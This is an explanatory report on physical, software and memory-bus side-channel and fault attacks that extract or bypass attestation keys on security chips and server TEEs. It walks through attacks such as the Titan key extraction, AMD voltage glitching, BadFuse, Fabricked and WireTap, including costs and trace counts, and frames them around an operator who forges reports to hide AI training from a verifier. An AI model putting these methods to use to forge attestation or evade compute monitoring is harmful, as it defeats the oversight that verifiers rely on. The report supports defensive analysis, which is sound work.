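This r is unrelated to the r in an ECDSA signature. For the guess k = 9, the predictions average 4 and differ from that average by −3, −2, 0, 2 and 3. The measurements average 14 and differ by −2, −3, 0, 3 and 2. The top of the formula is 6 + 6 + 0 + 6 + 6 = 24 and the bottom is √(26 × 26) = 26, so r is 0.92. For the guess k = 0, the same calculation gives 2/√(2 × 26), or 0.28.

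With only five traces, a few of the other 254 guesses would probably reach 0.92 by luck. As the attacker adds traces, the correlations of most wrong guesses shrink towards zero while that of the right guess stays about the same, until it stands out. The attacker doesn't need to know when the chip handles the byte, because they can calculate the correlation at every point of the trace and look for a spike. Repeating this for all 16 bytes of a 128-bit AES key means testing 16 × 256 = 4,096 guesses, whereas trying whole keys would take up to 2¹²⁸.

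### How many traces an attack needs

The number of traces depends mainly on how strongly the right guess correlates with the measurements. The usual estimate, which belongs to the methods taught in Mangard, Oswald and Popp's textbook *Power Analysis Attacks*, is

n = 3 + 8 · (z / ln((1 + r)/(1 − r)))²

Here n is the number of traces and ln is the natural logarithm. The value z depends on how confident the attacker wants to be of telling the right guess from a wrong one, and it is 3.719 for 99.99 per cent confidence. At that confidence, the formula gives about 2,750 traces for a correlation of 0.1 and about 277,000 for a correlation of 0.01.

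For small correlations, the attack needs roughly 28/r² traces, so cutting the correlation to a tenth makes it take a hundred times as long. When noise is much stronger than the signal, doubling the noise power about doubles the number of traces needed. This slows the attack but often leaves it practical. A chip that encrypts a hundred times a second would supply 277,000 traces in about 46 minutes.

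Kocher and colleagues also concluded that shielding, quieter circuits and added noise all raise the number of traces an attacker needs, perhaps beyond what anyone could collect, but generally can't reduce the signal to zero. Protected chips do force attackers to collect far more traces. Bottinelli and Bos (2015), in *Computational Aspects of Correlation Power Analysis*, say that sophisticated attacks often have to process many millions of them.

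A designer can also limit how many traces an attacker can collect for one key. Nagpal describes a protocol that uses each key for just two encryptions, and Kocher and colleagues suggest counters that restrict a key's use. Attestation keys are harder to protect this way because verifiers recognise a chip by its certified key, so the key has to stay the same across many reports, and the owner can request reports at will. A limit of one report a minute would slow an owner who is collecting traces without affecting a verifier who sends a challenge every hour.

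### Practising on an identical chip

In a profiled attack, also called a template attack, the attacker first collects measurements from a separate device that is similar or identical to the target and trains a model on them (Oberhansl, Schink and colleagues, 2025, *Breaking ECDSA with Electromagnetic Side-Channel Attacks*). The attack on the target then typically needs only a small number of traces. As early as 1999, Kocher and colleagues could use a template method to find DES keys on most smart cards with fewer than 15 traces.

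Profiling attacks require more of the attacker than the other methods do, because the attacker needs a second device to run and monitor, normally one whose secrets they know. A thief with one stolen phone may find that hard. The operator of 10,000 identical accelerators has plenty of chips to practise on, but doesn't initially know any of their attestation keys. If it obtained one key by some other route, it could use that chip to train attacks on the others, because anyone who knows the private key d can calculate the nonce k = s⁻¹(h + r·d) mod n for every signature the chip makes and match it to the trace.

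Profiles don't always transfer from one device to another. They depend on the signal looking the same in training and in the attack, and a small change in the chip's packaging or the probe's position can alter it.

### Measuring fields and using the chip's own sensors

Electromagnetic analysis uses the same statistics as power analysis, but the measurements come from a small coil or antenna instead of the supply line. A coil held close to the chip picks up one area more strongly than the rest, which helps when other parts of the chip are busy. The signal is much weaker at a distance, and *Injected and Leaked* (2026) identifies this as the main limit on passive eavesdropping. It proposes sending an electromagnetic signal into the device, where it interacts with the hardware and exposes more of the leakage. An owner who can open the server has little need for this technique, but it would matter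 to someone who can get no closer than the next room.

Some chips contain circuits that an attacker can use to measure power without outside equipment. The survey *Application-Specific Power Side-Channel Attacks and Countermeasures* (2025) describes an attack by O'Flynn and Dewar on a microcontroller with a TEE. Ordinary software outside the protected area triggered encryptions inside it while the chip's own voltage converter sampled the power supply. The survey also covers work by Gnad and colleagues on an FPGA, a chip whose circuits customers can reconfigure. A customer using one part of the chip recovered about half the bytes of an AES key in use in another part, from up to 100,000 traces collected in less than three hours.

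### How a few leaked bits add up to a signing key

An attacker who learns one full nonce k can use the signature equation to compute the ECDSA private key d. On a protected chip, though, an attacker usually learns only a few bits of each nonce. The attacker can't recover a whole nonce by combining bits from many signatures, as they could with the bytes of an AES key, because each signature uses a new k. But the private key stays the same, so each partly leaked nonce rules out some possible values of d.

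In the small example with n = 19 and d = 7, the chip signed h = 4 and produced r = 3 and s = 5. Suppose a side channel reveals only that k was below 6. The attacker computes the k that each of the 18 possible keys implies, and only the keys 2, 7, 10, 13 and 18 give a k between 1 and 5. The chip then signs h = 2, producing r = 5 and s = 9, and the side channel again reveals that k was below 6. For this signature, the five remaining keys imply k values of 14, 2, 10, 18 and 6, respectively, so only the key 7 is left.

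Suppose an attacker learns four bits of each nonce used with a 256-bit key. For each signature, a wrong key has a 1 in 16 chance of implying a nonce that fits those four bits. There are about 2²⁵⁶ possible keys, so the attacker needs at least 64 signatures (16⁶⁴ = 2²⁵⁶) before all the wrong keys can be expected to be ruled out. A 384-bit key such as AMD's would need at least 96.

Attackers can't test all 2²⁵⁶ keys, so they turn the equations into a problem about a lattice, a regular grid of points in many dimensions. They build the lattice from the public parts of the signatures so that one of its points has the unknown parts of the nonces as coordinates. The leaked bits make these unknown parts smaller, which puts that point unusually close to the origin. Standard algorithms can often find the point, and attackers can then calculate the private key from it. One misread bit can spoil the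 whole calculation, so attackers discard signatures they aren't sure of and try again with different selections.

### The attack on Google's Titan security key

The Titan Security Key is a small device that proves a user's identity at login. A website sends it a challenge, and it signs the challenge with an ECDSA key that should never leave the device. A server does much the same in attestation. The signing takes place in a secure element, a chip built to protect keys. Google said the Titan's secure element was designed to resist physical attacks aimed at extracting its secrets.

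In *A Side Journey to Titan*, Lomne and Roche (2021) of the French security company NinjaLab report extracting a private key from a Google Titan security key, whose secure element is NXP's A7005a. They had no description of how the chip computed signatures, and no Titan whose private key they knew. So they bought a similar NXP smart card, available for about €20, that used the same cryptographic library and let them load their own keys.

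The card could check signatures as well as make them. Checking involves no secret, and NXP had left out some protections there, presumably to save time. This helped Lomne and Roche work out the library's method. It handles the nonce two bits at a time, in 128 steps, each with one doubling and one addition, so simple power analysis reveals nothing. It also randomises how it represents points on the curve. But each step uses one of a few stored points, chosen according to the two bits, and the emissions differed slightly with the choice. One of the two bits leaked more clearly than the other, and Lomne and Roche used only that one.

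They tested the attack on 4,000 signatures from the card and then turned to the Titan. To get close enough to the chip, they dissolved part of its package with acid, without disabling the chip, and placed a coil half a millimetre wide above it. They recorded 6,000 signatures in about six hours. The set-up, including the computer, cost about €10,000.

Lomne and Roche decided against a profiled attack because the two chips had different packages and they could hardly place the coil in exactly the same position on both. Instead, they used a clustering program that sorted the recordings of each step into two groups without training. They kept only nonces with a run of at least five bits that the program classified as zero with high confidence. Of 6,000 nonces, 156 qualified. Seven of these contained errors, so Lomne and Roche ran the lattice calculation on random selections of 80 until one worked,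 which took a few tens of attempts. With data from the test card, each attempt had taken about 100 seconds on an ordinary computer.

The preparation took more than four months, but repeating the attack would take less than a day. Lomne and Roche scored the attack at 27 points under the Common Criteria, an international system for rating security products. That score corresponds to resistance against attackers of moderate ability. NXP confirmed that its library was vulnerable up to version 2.9 on two families of chips. Lomne and Roche recommended adding a random multiple of the curve's order to each nonce, which would make the attack much harder. NinjaLab later broke secure elements from another large manufacturer, Infineon, with an attack called EUCLEAK.

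The A7005a was already an old design, and the attack doesn't show that a modern accelerator leaks in the same way, but it gives a rough idea of the time and money required. The operator in the data centre example needs about a thousand accelerators for its hidden training run. If each took six hours to record, one set-up would need 250 days and ten would need 25. Ten sets of equipment would cost about €100,000, which is small compared with the roughly $30 million cost of the thousand chips. However, an inspector could easily see that someone had opened a chip with acid.

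### Extracting AMD's keys with voltage faults

Power analysis has to overcome whatever protection the signing code has, but a fault attack can avoid that code altogether. *One Glitch to Rule Them All* (Buhren, Krachenfels and colleagues, 2021) showed this on the AMD Secure Processor, the small processor that holds the attestation keys.

When an AMD server starts, permanent code in the Secure Processor checks that AMD has approved the firmware. Buhren and Krachenfels briefly lowered the supply voltage during this check. Most attempts failed and the machine restarted, but occasionally the processor accepted their own firmware, which could then read out the secrets. The attack worked on the first three generations of AMD's Epyc server processors (Zen 1, Zen 2 and Zen 3).

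The two main components together cost about $42, and preparing a machine for the attack took less than four hours. An automated system then made about 1,100 attempts an hour, succeeding after an average of 13.5 minutes on Zen 1 and 46.5 minutes on Zen 3. The attack extracted secrets directly from the processor, so it didn't require collecting traces or recovering nonces.

The extracted secrets also let an attacker bypass the one-way calculation that ties AMD's attestation key, the VCEK, to the firmware version. The chip starts from one secret and hashes it repeatedly, more times for an older version than for a newer one. Buhren and Krachenfels obtained the secret near the start of the chain on a Zen 3 chip, so they could derive that chip's valid VCEK for every possible firmware version. They published signatures made with the extracted keys, and anyone could check those signatures against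 AMD's certificates.

A buyer of attestation cannot protect itself by guarding its own machines, because an attacker can take any one chip of the right kind to a workshop, extract its key there, and sign false reports in that chip's name. Buhren and Krachenfels concluded that customers must consider SEV's remote attestation broken on all three generations. AMD acknowledged their findings but gave them no official statement about the attack. Shen and Qin later obtained the same root secret on Zen 3, which AMD sold as Milan, using only software.

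The usual remedy, found in modern smart cards, is a circuit that monitors the supply voltage and raises an alarm when it drops. Nvidia has patented a version in which parts of a chip with separate power supplies monitor one another. Buhren and Krachenfels thought the idea promising but warned that some voltage drops might still go undetected. They doubted that moving the voltage regulator into the chip would be enough, because electromagnetic pulses can cause faults without interfering with the power supply.

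Intel processors have had similar problems. After the Plundervolt attack, Intel closed the software interface that had let attackers change the processor's voltage. In an attack they called VoltPillager, Chen and colleagues then connected wires to the line between the processor and its voltage regulator and caused faults in SGX enclaves on the updated machines.

### Recent results and current server chips

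Security chips like the Titan's are small and slow, whereas a server processor has many cores running at several GHz. For years it was unclear how much protection this complexity gave. Oberhansl and colleagues, from the Fraunhofer institute AISEC and Germany's Federal Office for Information Security, tested this on the Fairphone 4, a 2021 phone. Its main processor is made on an 8-nanometre process, runs at up to 2.2 GHz, and constantly changes its speed and moves programs between cores. Earlier electromagnetic attacks on ECDSA in phones had targeted chips made on processes of 28 nanometres or more and running at 1.4 GHz at most.

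Researchers used a coil and laboratory equipment to recover ECDSA nonces from OpenSSL, a widely used cryptographic library. The attack worked even against complete Android apps with background activity. They also found that a countermeasure in another library, libgcrypt, did not fully prevent the attack. They concluded that attacks on phones had become harder since the earlier work but remained possible, and that critical applications should use certified secure elements.

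They point out that a phone's TEE runs on the same processor as ordinary software and therefore lacks the defences against physical measurement that a secure element typically has. The same reasoning applies to servers that use Intel's quoting enclave, which signs reports on the processor's main cores. The phone results can't show whether the enclave's code leaks in a usable way.

AMD's separate Secure Processor looks more like a secure element, but a separate processor leaks too unless its designers prevent it. Karabulut and Azarderakhsh (2025) attacked Caliptra's circuit for ML-DSA, a signature method meant to withstand quantum computers, and recovered its secret keys by correlation analysis with about 10,000 traces. Caliptra is an open-source root of trust that Google, AMD and Microsoft helped develop, and Saarinen's summary of a conference talk cites an October 2024 AMD post about integrating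 it into AMD products. The attack was on an early version of the circuit running on an FPGA, not on a finished server chip. According to the project's *AdamsBridge SCA Presentation*, masking the design to protect it makes it six times larger.

AI hardware has had less attention. Researchers have physically attacked systems running language models, but *Hardware Design and Security in the Era of Chiplets and LLMs* (2026) notes that most, if not all, of these were ordinary single-chip systems. Many large processors now consist of several smaller chips, or chiplets, in one package. The paper considers attacks on chiplet-based AI systems equally realistic, but describes them as a future risk.

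As of October 2026, nobody appears to have publicly demonstrated recovering an attestation key from a current Intel or AMD server processor, or an Nvidia accelerator, with an external power or electromagnetic probe. Researchers have extracted keys from server hardware by other physical methods. They used voltage faults on AMD's first three Epyc generations, and they recovered Intel's attestation keys through memory-bus attacks.

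The lack of a published attack is weak evidence that these chips are safe. Most research on physical leakage has used smart cards and other small devices, which are easier to obtain and measure, and state laboratories have little reason to publish what they find. An attacker who owns the server can also reduce the noise that helps hide the leakage by stopping all other work on the machine.

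## Leakage that software can observe

Ordinary software can observe some leakage without a coil or a probe. A program can time an operation, detect how another program has changed the processor's caches, or read the power and activity counters that a chip provides for its operator. An attacker who uses these methods does not need to open the case and can run the same program on every machine in the building. Manufacturers can repair many of these leaks with an update, but a few remain for the life of the chip.

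### Signing time

Paul Kocher described timing attacks in 1996, three years before he and his colleagues published differential power analysis. A common method of computing with a secret key processes it bit by bit and performs an extra multiplication for each 1. The total time shows roughly how many ones the key contains, but not where they are. Kocher found their positions by comparing many timings. Some inputs make a multiplication slightly slower, and an attacker who guesses that a bit is 1 can calculate which inputs would slow the multiplication for that bit. If the recorded times are longer for those inputs, the guess is probably right.

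The usual defence is constant-time code, which takes the same time whatever the secret is. In *TPM-FAIL*, Moghimi, Sunar and colleagues (2019) found that some certified security products lacked it. They studied Trusted Platform Modules (TPMs), which hold keys and sign reports on the software a computer has loaded. A TPM can be a separate chip or, in Intel's version, firmware on a small processor in the chipset. They tested TPMs from four makers, and only Nuvoton's signed in constant time. Infineon's timing varied, but with no apparent way to exploit it. With Intel's and STMicroelectronics' TPMs, an attacker could recover the signing keys from the timing.

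Intel's TPM took about 130 milliseconds to produce an ECDSA signature. It processed the nonce k four bits at a time and skipped leading groups of zeros, which saved about a millisecond per group. A quick signature therefore showed that k began with at least four zeros. With 78 such signatures, Moghimi and colleagues had a 92 per cent chance of recovering the private key by the lattice method. The theoretical minimum is close to that, at 64 signatures for a 256-bit key and four leaked bits per signature. One nonce in 16 begins with four zeros, so they had to collect about 1,248 signatures to get 78, and this took under four minutes.

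The TPM command that produces attestation reports also leaked. Against another signature scheme, ECSchnorr, the researchers recovered a key from 1,040 signatures collected in a minute and a half. Recovering a key from the STMicroelectronics chip took more signatures, but fewer than 40,000. That chip was certified under a Common Criteria profile that explicitly covers timing attacks.

The most precise measurements required administrator rights, which a machine's owner already has. But Moghimi and colleagues also showed that someone other than the owner can steal a key. They attacked a virtual private network server that kept its login key in Intel's TPM, and recovered the key from a client machine by timing 45,000 login attempts. The two machines shared a local network, so the experiment doesn't show that the attack would work across the internet.

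Intel traced the leak to an outdated version of its cryptographic library and released new firmware in November 2019, nine months after the researchers reported the problem. STMicroelectronics supplied an updated version of its chip, which resisted the attack. Neither repair protects a key that an attacker has already copied, so the verifier also has to require a new one.

### Caches and speculative execution

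A processor keeps recently used data in caches, small on-chip memories that respond much faster than main memory. Programs running on the same processor often share them. An attacker's program can fill part of a cache with its own data, wait while the victim runs, and then time how long that data takes to load. If it loads slowly, the victim has pushed it out, revealing roughly which addresses the victim used. When an AES program looks up S(p XOR k) in a table in memory, the address it reads depends on the key byte k, so its cache use can expose the key.

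On an AMD server, the hypervisor also decides when to interrupt a virtual machine, which gives it some control over when to observe it. Asad and colleagues note that AMD has added options, such as cache partitioning, that make attacks considerably harder without eliminating them.

Speculative execution also lets an attacker reach data that the victim never used in a revealing way. To avoid waiting, a processor starts on instructions before determining whether they should run. When a program tried to read a byte that it wasn't allowed to read, some processors fetched the byte anyway and briefly let the next instructions use it. When the permission check failed, they discarded the results, but not the changes to the cache. An attacker could therefore include an instruction that used the secret byte to choose which entry of a table to load. If the byte was 9, entry 9 stayed in the cache, and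 the attacker could identify it by timing all 256 entries and finding the one that loaded fastest.

In *Foreshadow* (2018), Jo Van Bulck, Marina Minkin and colleagues used this effect to obtain Intel's SGX attestation keys. The quoting enclave, which signs the reports, stores its attestation key on disk, encrypted with a sealing key that the processor derives. The sealing key passes through the cache like any other data, so the researchers could read it, decrypt the attestation key and sign reports about any software they liked. At the time, Intel used EPID, a group signature scheme designed for privacy, in which a signature shows that some genuine chip in a large group produced it but not which one. This made a stolen key hard to trace.

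Intel released fixes, but in 2020 Stephan van Schaik and colleagues extracted attestation keys again in *SGAxe*. Their machines had those fixes, and Intel's attestation service still accepted the machines as up to date. SGAxe exploited a different leak, in which data leaving the cache passed through an internal buffer that another program could sample.

### How Intel renews keys after a leak

Intel responded to both attacks with a procedure it calls TCB recovery. The trusted computing base, or TCB, is the set of components whose failure would defeat the protection. The procedure starts with new microcode, low-level code inside the processor that Intel can replace. The microcode stops the leak and raises the processor's security version number. The processor derives its keys partly from this number, so the updated machine gets new sealing and identity keys, and it also obtains a new attestation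 key. Intel certifies the new keys and marks the old version as out of date.

Suppose version 10 leaks and version 11 doesn't. A processor running version 10 can derive keys for version 10 and earlier versions, but not for version 11. Someone who stole a version 10 key can still sign reports with it, and its certificate is still genuine, so verifiers protect themselves by rejecting anything below version 11. A verifier who still accepts version 10 for customers who are slow to update will also accept reports forged with the stolen key.

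Renewal can't restore confidence in old reports. If the operator of the 10,000 accelerators has spent six months handing over certificates signed under version 10 when the leak becomes known, the other state can no longer tell which of them, if any, are false. It could only find out from separate evidence from the same months. Renewal also works only if the new version has no leak of its own, and SGAxe came less than two years after Foreshadow.

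The method works only if the secrets fused into the chip stay secret. Foreshadow and SGAxe obtained keys that the processor had derived from those secrets for a particular version. An attacker who learned the fused secrets themselves could compute the keys for future versions as well as past ones.

### Power and activity counters

Processors measure their own power use to help operators manage heat and electricity costs. On Intel chips running Linux, any program could once read these measurements. Moritz Lipp, Andreas Kogler and colleagues showed in *PLATYPUS* (2020) that the readings varied with the data a program handled, much as an external power trace does. The readings updated only about a thousand times a second, too slowly to follow individual operations, so the researchers made the processor repeat the same work and averaged the results. They extracted an RSA key from an SGX enclave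 in about 100 minutes. AES keys took between 26 and 277 hours, depending on the noise.

Linux developers responded by restricting the power readings to administrators. This doesn't protect an enclave, which is supposed to keep administrators out, so Intel also released a microcode update. When SGX is enabled, the update makes it hard to use the reported power to distinguish runs of the same instruction on different data.

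Power consumption can leak secrets even when software can't read the power measurements. Processors lower their clock speed when they draw too much power, and in *Hertzbleed* (2022) Yingchen Wang, Riccardo Paccagnella and colleagues showed that this turns differences in power into differences in time. Constant-time code uses a fixed number of clock cycles, but the length of each cycle changes with the clock speed. They recovered complete keys over a network from two implementations of SIKE, a key-exchange method meant to resist quantum computers, in 36 and 89 hours.

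SIKE was an unusually easy target because an attacker could choose inputs that made large parts of the calculation become zero, and nobody appears to have recovered an attestation key in this way. But the leak comes from how the chips manage power, and neither Intel nor AMD planned to change that through microcode. An operator can switch off the speed changes, but this greatly reduces performance. Otherwise, the cryptographic software has to provide the protection.

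Performance counters record events such as completed instructions, branches taken and cache misses. In *CounterSEVeillance* (2025), Stefan Gast, Hannes Weissteiner and colleagues showed that a hypervisor could stop a confidential virtual machine (VM) on AMD's SEV-SNP after each instruction and read these counters. The readings revealed what kind of instruction the VM had just executed and often which way a branch had gone. Using them, the researchers recovered a 4096-bit RSA key from one signature in less than eight minutes.

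This key belonged to software in the virtual machine. AMD's own attestation key stays in the AMD Secure Processor, whose activity the main cores' counters don't measure. The result still matters for attestation because a report can also authenticate the public key used for the virtual machine's encrypted connection. An operator who learns the matching private key can impersonate the attested machine, even though the report is still genuine.

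Proposals for metering AI chips rely on some of the same counters that attackers use. More detailed readings would make it easier to tell training from inference, but would also reveal more about any secret the chip handles. Attackers and verifiers differ most in how often they need a reading. An attacker like the one in *CounterSEVeillance* needs one after every instruction, while a verifier checking for a training run of several weeks could use an hourly total.

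A meter could therefore keep the detailed counts inside its signing firmware and release only hourly totals. An attack that needed 277,000 separate readings would then take almost 32 years. That estimate is too high if the owner can make the chip repeat one secret operation for the whole hour, because each total would carry much more information, as the averaging in *PLATYPUS* shows. Limiting how often the chip uses each key would help prevent such repetition.

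It is harder to decide who should have access to performance counters. Shen and Qin report that AMD's recent processors can virtualise these counters to keep a hypervisor from observing a guest's activity. This would also prevent a verifier from classifying workloads by reading the counters from the hypervisor, so the verifier would have to monitor from somewhere more privileged. Such restrictions block only the easier software route, since an owner can still take physical measurements with a coil and a spare chip.

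### AMD's chain of version keys

The one-way calculation that ties AMD's attestation key, the VCEK, to the firmware version is a chain of hashes. Each piece of updatable firmware has a security version number v between 0 and 255. In simplified form, permanent code in the Secure Processor takes the root secret from the fuses and applies a hash function H to it 255 − v times:

seedᵥ = H(H(… H(root) …)), with H applied 255 − v times

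Version 3 thus gets the result of 252 hashes and version 4 the result of 251. Firmware at version 4 can hash its own seed once more to obtain the seed for version 3. Firmware at version 3 can't feasibly obtain the seed for version 4, because it would have to find the input of a hash from its output. On AMD's Milan processors, the bootloader, the SEV firmware and the microcode each have a version number, and each stage starts its chain from the previous stage's result. The permanent code then blocks the root secret from being read again until the next restart.

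Shen and Qin describe a flaw they call MilanLaunchy. When Milan loads encrypted firmware, it checks AMD's signature on the encrypted file but not on the decrypted result, so an attacker who interferes with the decryption key can make the chip run firmware AMD never approved. AMD listed the flaw in a bulletin in 2021 with few technical details, stopped distributing encrypted firmware, and raised the version number.

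The permanent code can't change, however, and nothing in Milan prevents an owner from reinstalling the old bootloader, so MilanLaunchy will work on these chips for as long as they run. Shen and Qin agree that AMD's response was still sound within this limit. An owner who reinstalls the old bootloader gets only the seed for the lowest version, and the hash chain prevents them from obtaining any newer key.

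Their second attack, BadFuse, defeated the chain itself by recovering the root secret. AMD had blocked software from reading the fuses that hold this secret, but not from writing to fuses. Shen and Qin found two independent ways to exploit this gap. The first gets the chip to accept firmware that claims version 255, for which the formula applies no hashes, so the firmware's seed is the root secret. The second works out the secret from how the derived key changes when the fuses are changed.

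As after the voltage-fault attack, the owner can then compute the chip's key for every version, even unreleased ones for which AMD's server already issues certificates. The version number in a report is meant to let the verifier check that the owner has installed the repairs, but on Milan it is no longer reliable evidence of this because the signer can choose the number.

AMD and the researchers disagree about how much this matters. AMD's *MilanLaunchy Firmware Loader* (2026), published on 12 May, calls MilanLaunchy a legacy attack that AMD mitigated in 2021 and that is not possible on modern firmware. When Shen and Qin reported BadFuse, AMD replied that its internal expert saw no need for action, since BadFuse requires MilanLaunchy first. Both statements are true of a machine that runs modern firmware. But the owner chooses the firmware, and needs the old version only long enough to extract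 the secret. A verifier in another country would see no difference afterwards.

The researchers demonstrated the attack only on Milan. AMD's next two generations also compare the decrypted firmware with a stored hash, which stops MilanLaunchy. For future chips, Shen and Qin recommend write-protecting the secret fuses. They also suggest deriving keys from a measurement of the firmware, so that altered firmware would get a useless key. AMD could then no longer attest to older versions from a newer one, or ship several releases under the same version number.

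### Forged reports from a chip that kept its key

*FABRICKED* (Schlüter, Wech and Shinde, 2026) forged AMD attestation reports without learning any key. In AMD's server processors, an interconnect called Infinity Fabric joins several smaller chips and routes each memory request to its destination. The motherboard's firmware sets some of these routes at start-up, even though SEV-SNP assumes that the operator may have tampered with that firmware. The firmware is then supposed to request a lock on the settings, but the Secure Processor never checked that it had done so.

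The researchers left the settings unlocked and diverted some of the Secure Processor's writes before they reached memory. Those writes should have set up the Reverse Map Table, which determines who may change each page of memory. The Secure Processor recorded a successful start, but the table still contained whatever the operator had put there. The operator could then alter protected pages, including the one that holds a virtual machine's measurement.

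To forge a report, Schlüter and colleagues replaced the measurement of a modified virtual machine with that of an approved one. The Secure Processor then used a genuine key to sign a report that contained a fresh challenge and the measurement the verifier expected, even though the machine was running something else. The forgery worked every time. The same access let them switch on debug mode, in 1.6 milliseconds on average, after the machine had passed attestation, and then read its memory. Masking and shielding would not have prevented either attack, because the key never leaked.

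The researchers tested the attack only on AMD's Zen 5 generation. AMD's *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration* (2026) also refers to some Zen 5-based products, but it lists corrected firmware for the two previous generations as well. Intel's TDX also has to guard against untrusted motherboard firmware. The researchers couldn't examine how Intel checks that firmware because the code and documentation are not public. An earlier review by Google's Project Zero found no weakness in those checks.

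Fabricked leaves the version number in the report intact, so a firmware update can address it and verifiers can check that the update is installed. AMD tells verifiers to accept SNP firmware values no lower than 5 for the EPYC 9005 series, 28 for the 8004 and 9004, and 29 for the 7003 (Milan), all in decimal. An owner who has used BadFuse to extract a Milan chip's root secret can sign a report with a value of 29 or higher, so for that series the minimum stops only owners who haven't done so.

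A second weakness is that the interconnect checks the Secure Processor's memory requests against the routes for devices before those for ordinary memory. Schlüter and colleagues could not tell whether this was a hardware fault that only a new generation of chips can correct. Either way, locking the settings properly is enough to stop Fabricked.

It did not solve the wider problem. In *BREAKFAST* (2026), Giersfeld, Schlüter and Shinde forged reports on Zen 4 and Zen 5 by another route through the same interconnect. They made the Secure Processor, which has the highest privileges on the chip, write values chosen by the operator to components that the operator couldn't change directly. They consider the two attacks part of a class and propose deeper design changes as well as immediate fixes.

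### Deciding whether an update is enough

In these cases, whether a flaw was in firmware or hardware did not determine whether it could be fixed. AMD addressed a flaw in the processor's permanent microcode loader by issuing new firmware and microcode, along with a version value that reports can include. MilanLaunchy is also a flaw in permanent code, and the hash chain limited its effect until BadFuse.

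More importantly, an owner who refuses or reverses the update can't hide this from the verifier if each version has its own key and the root secret is safe. If an update changes only the code and leaves the old key in use, the verifier can't tell a repaired machine from a thief with a copy of its key.

| Attack | What the manufacturer can repair on existing chips | What the verifier should do |
|---|---|---|
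| TPM-Fail | Intel's firmware TPM, by update | Accept only keys created after the repair |
| Foreshadow and SGAxe | The leak and the derived keys, by microcode | Refuse older security versions |
| PLATYPUS | The power readings, by microcode | Refuse older security versions |
| Hertzbleed | Only the cryptographic software | Ask how that software protects its secrets |
| CounterSEVeillance | Only software whose steps depend on secrets, unless the chip can hide its counters | Ask whether the feature is available and switched on |
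| Fabricked | The missing check, by firmware | Refuse firmware below AMD's minimum |
| BadFuse | Nothing published for Milan | Stop treating Milan reports as sufficient evidence |

Even a complete repair takes time. Schlüter and colleagues reported Fabricked in August 2025. According to AMD, the first corrected firmware came out on 26 November and the public notice on 14 April 2026. Most verifiers could not have known before April that they should raise their minimum version, so an operator who had found the flaw independently would have had about eight months after the report to exploit it. A thousand of the accelerators would need about half that time for the hidden training run.

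## Leakage on the memory bus

A server processor holds only a small part of its data on the chip. The rest travels over a set of wires, called the memory bus, to modules plugged into the motherboard. Intel's and AMD's server TEEs encrypt this data, but the operator can still reach the bus without opening the processor. Since late 2024, researchers with access to the memory have extracted Intel's attestation keys and made genuine chips sign false reports. The weakness is in how the processors encrypt memory, which no update can change on existing chips.

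### Why server processors encrypt memory as they do

Memory protection can offer three separate guarantees. Confidentiality means someone who reads the memory can't tell what it contains. Integrity means the processor detects if someone else has altered the data. Freshness means data read from memory is the version most recently written. Integrity doesn't imply freshness, because an old value that the processor wrote can still pass an integrity check.

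Intel's early SGX processors for personal computers offered all three. They kept a counter for each small block of memory, increased it with every write, and used it in the encryption, so the same data produced a different ciphertext each time. Each block also had a message authentication code that depended on the counter, so the code no longer matched if an attacker put an old block back.

With an 8-byte counter for each 64-byte block, 512 megabytes of protected memory needs 64 megabytes of counters, which is too much to keep on the chip. If the processor stored the counters in outside memory, an attacker could restore an old counter along with the old data. SGX therefore used an integrity tree, in which each group of counters has its own counter and code, each group of those has another, and so on up to a root that stays on the chip. Every write changes the root, which an attacker on the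 bus can't reach.

Cloud customers wanted to protect far more memory. *TEE.fail*, a poster by Chuang, Seto and colleagues, reports that Intel changed the encryption to raise the limit on protected memory from 512 megabytes to one terabyte. With an 8-byte counter for each block, a terabyte would need 128 gigabytes of counters. If each group in the tree covered eight items, the tree would grow from 8 levels to 12, and a single read could require checks at several of them. The server designs left the tree out. The researchers behind Battering RAM, one of the attacks described below, told The Hacker News (2025) that Intel and AMD had omitted freshness checks to protect more memory. *TEE Anchor* (2026) reports that Intel has since discontinued the older design, partly for performance reasons.

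Server processors use AES-XTS or the closely related AES-XEX instead. In simplified form, the processor encrypts a 16-byte block P as

C = E(P XOR T) XOR T

Here E is AES with a key that stays on the chip, and T, the tweak, is a number that depends on the key and the block's address. The same data therefore encrypts to different ciphertexts at different addresses. At any one address, though, the encryption is deterministic, so the same data always produces the same ciphertext. If the processor writes 7, then 9, then 7 again to the same address, someone watching the bus sees one ciphertext, then another, then the first one again. The observer doesn't know that the first ciphertext stands for 7, but does know that the same value has come back.

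*YAVIN* (2026) notes that AES-XTS also provides no integrity or replay protection. An attacker can exploit the design passively, by looking for repeated ciphertexts, or actively, by making the processor accept old ones.

### Reading a nonce from repeated ciphertexts

To multiply the fixed curve point G by the signature nonce k, many cryptographic libraries use windowed scalar multiplication, which processes several bits of k at a time. With 4-bit windows, the program first prepares a table of 16 entries, from 0·G to 15·G. It then works through k from the highest bits down, each time multiplying the running result by 16 and adding the table entry for the next four bits. A 256-bit nonce has 64 windows, so the program makes 64 table lookups.

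A smaller example uses 2-bit windows and a table of four entries. Let k be 155, which is 10 01 10 11 in binary. The windows have the values 2, 1, 2 and 3, and the running result goes from 2·G to 9·G, 38·G and finally 155·G. If the program copies each chosen entry to the same temporary location before adding it, an observer on the bus sees four ciphertexts at that location. The first and third are identical, so the observer learns that the first and third windows are equal. With a dictionary that links each ciphertext to a table entry, the observer can read all four values and reconstruct k.

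Chuang and colleagues built such a dictionary for the full-size calculation. Each ciphertext they recognise gives four bits of the nonce, so 64 of them give all of it. An attacker who missed a few could still recover the private key. Three unread lookups leave 16³ = 4,096 possible nonces, and the attacker can calculate the private key that each one implies and check it against the chip's public key.

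An attacker who has k can use the signature equation to compute the private key from a single signature. Suitable equipment can record the digital values on a memory bus exactly, unlike the Titan's noisy emissions, so the attacker does not need averaging or lattice calculations.

Constant-time code doesn't prevent this. It reads all 16 entries at every step and keeps only the one it needs, so its timing and the addresses it uses don't depend on k. But it still has to store that entry, and deterministic encryption turns the 16 possible entries into 16 recognisable ciphertexts. Constant-time code may even make the attack easier, because it stores the entry in the same place every time.

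### Stealing Intel's attestation keys with WireTap and TEE.fail

WireTap, published in autumn 2025 by researchers from Georgia Tech and Purdue University, used this leak against SGX on Intel's third-generation Xeon servers, which have DDR4 memory. The passive interposer only recorded traffic. According to SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security*, the researchers could build it from second-hand electronics for less than $1,000. They slowed the memory bus so their equipment could keep up, and extracted the machine's attestation key within 45 minutes, as SC Media's *Intel SGX defenses threatened by novel WireTap intrusion* reports.

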